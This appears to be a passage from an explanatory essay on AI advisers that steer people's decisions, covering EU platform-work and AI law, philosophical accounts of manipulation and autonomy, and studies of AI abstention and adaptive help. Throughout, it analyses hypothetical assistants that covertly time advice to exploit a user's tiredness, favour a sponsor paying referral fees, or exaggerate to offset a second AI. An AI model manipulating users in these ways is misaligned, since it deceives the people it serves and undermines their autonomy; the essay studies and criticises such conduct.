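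Workers' accounts are bleaker, but they come mostly from delivery and ride-hailing. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a French survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. In the organisation's research outside the EU, workers described spending 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Eurofound, an EU research agency, found that over 40 per cent of platform workers experience intrusive surveillance, limited autonomy and game-like features in their work. At a trade union conference described in ETUC's *Clock ticking for national governments on platform directive*, a rider said that having no guaranteed basic rate of pay had endangered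 their physical and mental health.

None of this isolates the effect of the algorithm. A courier earning €4 an hour under a human dispatcher would also be poor and anxious, and low piece rates and unpaid waiting existed before apps. Researchers would have to compare similar workers on the same pay with and without the software. There is also evidence that drivers value the freedom these platforms offer. Keith Chen and colleagues estimated in 2019, from Uber's records, that choosing their own hours made the work worth more than twice as much to drivers as it would have been under a less flexible arrangement. But drivers who choose their hours can still have little control over what happens once they log in.

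### What does the EU's Platform Work Directive require?

The most detailed law on these systems is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers people who find work through digital platforms that use automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

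The directive defines automated decision-making to include systems that merely *support* a decision about, for example, someone's pay, hours or access to jobs. A company therefore can't escape the rules by having an employee approve what the software proposes. The main rules are these:

- Platforms may not use these systems to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, to collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work, or to predict whether someone will exercise a right such as joining a union.
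- They must tell workers in writing which systems they use, the main factors those systems consider and how much each factor counts, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment.
- At least every two years, they must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers. The staff who do this must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for using it.
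- Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account, or take another decision that does equivalent harm.
- Workers can demand an explanation of any decision these systems make or support, and can ask for a review. The platform must reply within two weeks.

Several of these rules apply directly to steering. If Ana's assistant were a delivery platform and she were one of its couriers, the directive would forbid it from timing offers for evenings when it detected that she was feeling low. Under the disclosure rule, Luis would learn whether declining counts against him.

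The protection has gaps, however. Only a person may decide to suspend Luis's account, but it is less clear that a person must also make the decision to send him fewer offers, which could cost him as much over a few months. He would be entitled to an explanation, but he would have to notice the drop first. The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers. This rule comes closest to addressing prompts backed by vague threats, but it protects only employees, whereas most of the others also cover the self-employed.

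Workers can't yet enforce most of these rights, because a directive binds governments and generally applies to companies only after a country has written it into national law. The deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026, and Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that all but four of the 27 member states had missed it. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employee status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. In late November, Human Rights Watch had found eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

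The European Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. The Commission can start proceedings against the late countries, and the EU's Court of Justice can eventually fine them. According to Europinione, Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told the news site EUobserver that delays were unsurprising in countries with recent or upcoming elections, such as Denmark, Hungary and Spain. She was more worried about Czechia, where she saw a serious risk that the government would use the new law to weaken protection for workers in other industries.

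## When is steering by advice wrong, and what can limit it?

Few people would defend a chatbot that talks investors into a worse fund, but it is harder to say whether anything is wrong with steering people towards choices that are good for them. In *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander explores that question through a short story, "The Whispering Earring". The earring whispers advice that is always better than what its wearer would have decided alone. It has no aims of its own and recommends only what will make her happiest, even if that is a half-hearted day at work and an evening in bed. In the story's records of 274 past wearers, nobody regretted following the advice, and everyone who ignored it was sorry.

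The earring's first advice to every new wearer is to take it off. If she keeps it on, it begins by commenting only on major decisions. As it gets to know her, it moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts, and finally to single muscle movements, which she performs by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in thinking, has wasted away.

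### Is anything lost when the advice is always right?

The story rules out bad advice, regret and conflicts of interest, so any remaining objection must be that the wearer has stopped deciding. One reader commented that it hardly mattered who was living such a good life, so long as someone was. Alexander replied by asking whether the reader would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived a similar but better life.

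An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, defends wearing the earring. If a wearer keeps her tastes, loves and memories after her neocortex is gone, the earring must be storing them, so perhaps she has moved to better hardware rather than died. The author compares the earring to the stimulants he takes for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which help him do what he already wanted to. He considers the earring's opening warning close to informed consent.

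A commenter objected that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, he would win more games but play less chess. This objection is stronger than the worm example because it doesn't depend on any theory of what makes someone the same person. Some activities are valuable partly because we do them ourselves. Ana would lose little by letting a machine compare pension fees, since only the result matters, but she would lose a good deal by letting it write all her letters to her mother. Choosing a job falls somewhere in between, because she wants a good job but may also find out what she cares about by choosing one.

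Another reader thought the brain damage made the earring too easy to reject, and imagined a pair of glasses instead. To the wearer, swindlers look dishonest, salad tastes wonderful and people proposing bad career moves have annoying voices. A dial sets the strength from 0 to 1, and at every setting the wearer feels that she is making her own choices. Ana's assistant is more like the glasses than the earring, because it changes how the five jobs look to her.

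People who rely on advice might also lose the ability to judge for themselves. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* takes this argument from John Stuart Mill, who thought that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. Someone who accepts good recommendations for ten years could still have every option but lose the skill to compare them. She would then struggle to notice if the adviser began to serve somebody else.

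As evidence, the essay cites a 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in which school students with ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on practice problems but 17 per cent worse on a later exam without it. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, so the loss depends on how an assistant helps. The study covered only a few mathematics lessons, which makes it weak evidence about the effects of a decade of career advice.

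### Hidden help and open self-interest

The earring serves its wearer and warns her of the danger. A real adviser may do only one of these. Suppose a nurses' charity runs an assistant that correctly predicts Ana would be happiest at the health centre. Without her knowledge, it puts that job first, brings it up on a morning when she has slept well, and mentions the bus ride last. A different assistant is sponsored by the clinic. Ana can read on its opening screen that the clinic pays a fee for every nurse who signs up, that the assistant lists the clinic first for this reason, and that it uses her records to choose its arguments.

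In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) treat manipulation as hidden influence, usually aimed at a weakness in how the target makes decisions. They think it can cost people money but harms their autonomy more deeply. If Ana doesn't know that someone is trying to influence her, she can't take that into account, and she acts on somebody else's plan while believing that the decision is entirely hers. By this test, the charity's assistant manipulates her and the clinic's doesn't, even though the charity's gives her better advice.

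The test may be too lenient on the clinic's assistant. Openness gives Ana a chance to resist, but in the fund experiment, knowing that a bank had an interest did not detectably protect investors. Sunstein, the co-author of *Nudge*, has also questioned how much an influencer has to reveal. If a government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets, must it also explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues answer that people need only a roughly correct idea of why the pictures are there and what they are meant to do. By that standard, the charity would have to tell Ana that its assistant times its advice, but would not have to give her the formula it uses.

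In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs adequate mental abilities, a decent range of options, and independence from other people's control. Manipulation doesn't remove any of her options, but it makes her less independent by distorting how she reaches decisions. This objection also applies to the charity's assistant, but Raz's account suggests a remedy. If Ana had asked in January to hear about big decisions only when she was rested, a well-timed message in March would be carrying out her own plan, even if she didn't notice the timing. Whether she agreed to the method beforehand may therefore matter more than whether she notices it being used.

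Raz's theory of authority is more favorable to the earring. He argues in the same book that one party normally has legitimate authority over another person if that person would act on her own reasons better by following its directives than by judging for herself. The earring easily passes this test. But Raz later added that getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. That is plausibly true of pension fees but not of marriage, so his theory separates the cases in roughly the same way as the objection about chess.

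John Danaher worries that nobody can follow the machine's reasoning. In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), he argued that public decisions are legitimate only if the people affected can take part in them and understand the reasons for them. He distinguished secret data collection from opaque reasoning and thought opacity was the harder problem, because people could consent to the collection and still not understand what the system did with the data. Better results don't solve this problem, and they make it more tempting to hand over decisions to a system that nobody understands.

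Danaher's argument has less force against a single private recommendation, because Ana owes nobody an explanation for her choice of job. The argument is stronger if the charity's assistant advises most of the country's nurses. Its rankings would then help determine which hospitals are short of staff, and patients who had never used it would have some claim to know how it worked. The clinic's assistant is open about its motive, but its owner may be unable to explain why the model chose a particular argument for Ana. Danaher's objection could therefore apply to it even if Susser and colleagues' objection does not.

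### Experts, choice engines and unavoidable influence

People already follow experts they don't understand, which is a good reply to the complaint that machine advice is opaque. Ana takes antibiotics without checking the pharmacology, and it would be odd to say that her doctor has taken over her life. But patients' trust in doctors is reasonable partly because doctors have to qualify, can lose their licences, and are often barred from taking payment for referrals. A charity could accept similar obligations, but the clinic's assistant is funded by the kind of referral fee that medical rules try to exclude.

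Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, argues that personalised advice can serve people's own aims better than general rules do. He starts with the failures of measures that treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people with good self-control than on those who struggle with it, and some people would pay not to receive reports on their energy use. He proposes *choice engines*, tools that use information about a person to recommend what she should choose. Suppose one car costs $800 more than another but would save its owner $8,000 over ten years. A buyer who gives too much weight to the present may reject the more expensive car, and a choice engine could show her the savings she would be giving up.

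Choice engines vary in how paternalistic they are. A mild one offers a menu of suitable options. A stronger one adds obstacles to choices it rates as bad, such as extra clicks or an "Are you sure?" prompt. The strongest forbids those choices, which is no longer steering in the sense used here. Sunstein argues in *Liberal AI* (2026) that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity while helping people overcome their biases.

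Sunstein's argument supports the charity's choice of job for Ana but not its secrecy, since he also wants legal safeguards against manipulation. It does not support the clinic's assistant, because he warns about engines that serve the provider, for example by enrolling workers in pension plans with high fees.

The harder problem is how a choice engine decides what Ana's aims are. Cosmos Institute points out that someone must decide which of her choices are biases and which are preferences. If she prefers higher pay now to a shorter commute, she may be neglecting her future, or she may need to pay the rent. A system that decides this for her also sets the standard for its own success. After years of following it, she may have come to want what it recommends, and its advice will then seem right from her records. Asking her about her aims would help, as asking people about their intentions did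 in the Dutch contest to predict births.

Sunstein's other defence, in *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, is that it is pointless to object to nudging as such because influence is unavoidable, and even the weather nudges people. He is right that one of the five jobs has to come first. But the owner could list them at random, or let Ana sort them by pay or distance. The owner does not have to sell the top place or wait for a night when she is tired. Sunstein's argument shows that we cannot demand no influence at all, but the particular influence each assistant uses still needs justification.

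### What does European law forbid?

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but the ban applies only under further conditions:

- The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
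- It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to.

A companion rule bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, but again only if significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

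Ana's original assistant secretly promotes the clinic when she is tired and short of money, and this timing might well count as manipulative. The owner could not defend it just by denying any aim to distort her choices, because the effect on her behaviour is enough. But a regulator would also have to show that the technique led people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. An experiment can show this for nurses on average, but not for Ana in particular.

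The requirement of significant harm is harder to meet. A job with more night shifts than she wanted may not meet it, and the few pence that investors lost in the fund experiment certainly would not. Under the Act's preamble, harm can build up over time, so a long series of small losses might count. It is less clear whether small losses spread over a million users would. Also under the preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Its example of a vulnerable economic situation is extreme poverty, which is much more severe than a low balance after rent day.

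Article 5 would probably also allow the other two assistants. Its ban is aimed at cases that combine a bad method with serious harm. The charity's assistant does Ana no harm, and the clinic's tells her what it is doing.

Consumer law sets a lower threshold. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices forbids traders to hide their commercial intent if this is likely to make an average consumer buy something they would not otherwise have bought. It doesn't require proof of significant harm. The rule fits a secret commission on an investment fund better than one on a job, because Ana isn't buying the job.

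Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't cover most advice, for a different reason. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. The article applies if a bank's software refuses Ana a loan, but if an assistant recommends the clinic and she signs the contract, she has made the decision herself, even if she accepts everything the assistant recommends within seconds.

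The EU's Court of Justice closed a similar gap in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores, and lenders decided on each loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But in that case, the lender used the score to decide about someone else. If the same reasoning covered people making their own choices, almost any influential recommendation could become a regulated decision, and courts may be reluctant to go that far.

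Other parts of the GDPR are more useful to Ana. Her sleep records may count as health data, which a company generally can't use without her explicit consent or another special ground. If she objects to a company using her data for direct marketing, it must stop. The Platform Work Directive has a rule against processing data on a worker's emotional state, but it would protect her only if she were working through a platform.

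The AI Act's duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot was due to apply from August 2026, but Ana could know that her adviser is a machine without knowing who pays for it. The European Commission's "digital omnibus" proposals of November 2025 would not have closed the gap in the rules on advice either. They would have clarified that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it, and they left the AI Act's ban on manipulation unchanged.

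### Duties of loyalty

Some legal scholars would regulate whose interests the adviser serves, whatever methods it uses. Jack Balkin has proposed treating companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers, who may not use what clients tell them against those clients. In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued for a *duty of loyalty*, which would forbid companies from using data or designing products in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Under a strict version of this duty, the clinic's fee would be a problem even if Ana knew about it, and nobody would have to prove that she suffered significant harm.

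Lawmakers have mostly confined such duties to particular services. American investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, including when software gives the advice. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 requires certain data intermediaries to act in people's best interests when helping them exercise their data rights, but this duty doesn't cover ordinary assistants. Broader proposals have not been adopted in the United States. Senator Brian Schatz introduced the Data Care Act, which included a duty of loyalty, in 2018 and reintroduced it in later sessions, but it has not passed. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

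Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company that earns its money from targeted advertising can't be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. They feared that calling such companies fiduciaries would make them look respectable without changing their business model. This objection is strong against a duty that only requires companies to manage their conflicts of interest, but weaker against a law that bans certain conflicts outright, since shareholders can't demand illegal profits.

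A duty of loyalty would be difficult to enforce, because the clinic may really be the best job for many nurses. An auditor could create a thousand fictitious nurses, run the assistant on each of them with and without the fee in its instructions, and compare how often it recommends the clinic. This would work well if the owner had only told the model about the fee. But if the owner had trained the model on revenue, the bias would be built in, and the auditor would have no neutral version for comparison. A duty of loyalty alone also might not stop the charity's assistant from hiding its methods, because that assistant does serve Ana.

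### Advisers that sometimes stay silent

Developers can also design an adviser to limit its influence. One approach is *abstention*, giving no advice in some cases, such as when the system's confidence is low. This should prevent some unintentional mistakes, but it also changes how people treat the advice they do get.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 455 people made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. One group received advice from an AI every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it gave no advice on two questions. But the researchers had picked those two questions at random, and all the advice in both groups was sound.

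Everyone received advice on the last two questions. The 30 per cent of people who rated their own financial skills highest followed it in 53.3 per cent of answers if they had experienced silence, and in 38.2 per cent if they had received constant advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1 per cent after silence and 73.4 per cent after constant advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

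Withholding some advice seems mainly to have kept the self-rated experts from tiring of the AI, since those who received constant advice followed it less over time. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of dealing with so many recommendations. But they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect remains unexplained.

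This result weakens the hope that abstention will protect people from slanted advice. The silences contained no information about quality, yet they made confident people more receptive to advice. The owner of Ana's assistant could exploit this by having it decline to comment on three of the jobs and then recommend the clinic. The experiment included no bad advice, so it can't show whether this would work.

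### Systems that learn when to help

A more ambitious adviser learns how much help to give each person. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose exercise plans for fictitious characters. On each question, the system could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button for requesting advice, or no help. It learned from the records of 142 people which form of help worked best in different circumstances, such as how uncertain the AI was and how much the person enjoyed effortful thinking.

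The researchers then tested the system in two experiments, the first with 316 people and the second with 964. A simulated AI supplied the recommendations and was wrong on 6 of 21 questions in the first experiment and 4 of 15 in the second. In both, people were more accurate with a system trained for accuracy than with one that always showed a recommendation and an explanation. Some groups were also more accurate than the AI. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed effortful thinking got 75 per cent right, compared with 71 per cent for the AI and 59 per cent for people without the AI. In the second, people who enjoyed effortful thinking less got 77 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for the AI.

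The system achieved this mostly by withholding help when the AI was wrong. That was easier than it would be in practice, because the information it had about each situation largely separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A real assistant can only roughly estimate when it is wrong. Even in the simulation, the results could have been better. People in the first experiment would have scored about 88 per cent if they had accepted every correct recommendation and got 59 per cent of the other questions right by themselves.

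Buçinca and colleagues also trained versions to help people learn, which is relevant to the worry that judgement weakens with disuse. In the first experiment, people who were less fond of effortful thinking learned more from such a version than from the one trained for accuracy, but the larger experiment found no difference. In the records used for training, these people pressed the button only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others, so it gave many of them no help.

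Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, draws a lesson for laws that rely on human oversight, such as the AI Act: adding a person to a system may not catch its errors unless someone has designed how the person and the AI work together. Adaptive help is a promising way to design that collaboration, but it protects people only if the system's owner wants it to. The owner could use the same method to learn which form of help makes each nurse most likely to choose the clinic, just by replacing accuracy with commission in the score.

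Ana could limit how often she takes the advice. One reader of Alexander's story proposed wearing the earring for only a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever recommended something without a plausible rationale. Days without advice would keep Ana in practice at making her own choices. Checking for a plausible rationale would catch little except obvious nonsense.

### A second adviser

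A second adviser under Ana's control could expose a slant in the first, but the first adviser's owner may be able to adjust for the second's advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model. In the model, an adviser wants to move a person's decision to a target and can predict what her personal AI will recommend, perhaps by asking the same chatbot.

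Suppose honest advice is to put 10 per cent of her savings into a fund, and the assistant's owner wants her to invest 20. Ana does what the assistant recommends if she hears nothing else, and takes the average if she also asks her personal AI, which recommends 10. Let p be the chance that she asks it. The owner picks the recommendation s that minimises the average squared miss:

(1 − p)(s − 20)² + p((s + 10)/2 − 20)²

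| How often Ana asks her own AI | Assistant recommends | What she invests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 20% |
| Half the time | 22% | 22% if she doesn't ask, 16% if she does |
| Always | 30% | 20% |

If Ana always asks for a second opinion, the owner exaggerates enough that she invests as much as she would have without it. The owner finds it hardest to steer her when she asks only sometimes, because the same recommendation has to work whether or not she asks. Even then, she invests 19 per cent on average in this example, almost all the way to the owner's target.

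The model is pessimistic because Ana never becomes suspicious. She gives both advisers fixed weights however far apart their advice is, whereas a real person might wonder why one recommends three times as much as the other. Exaggeration is also less useful when the choice is between separate options. The assistant can recommend 30 per cent to get 20, but it can't recommend anything beyond taking the clinic job.

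The owner's method also depends on predicting the second adviser. That is easy if Ana asks a public chatbot a standard question, but much harder if her own AI uses bank records, messages and past decisions that the owner has never seen. Data that might help an owner steer her could then make her second adviser harder to counter. This would work only if Ana kept those records from the first assistant, which has already had three years of them.
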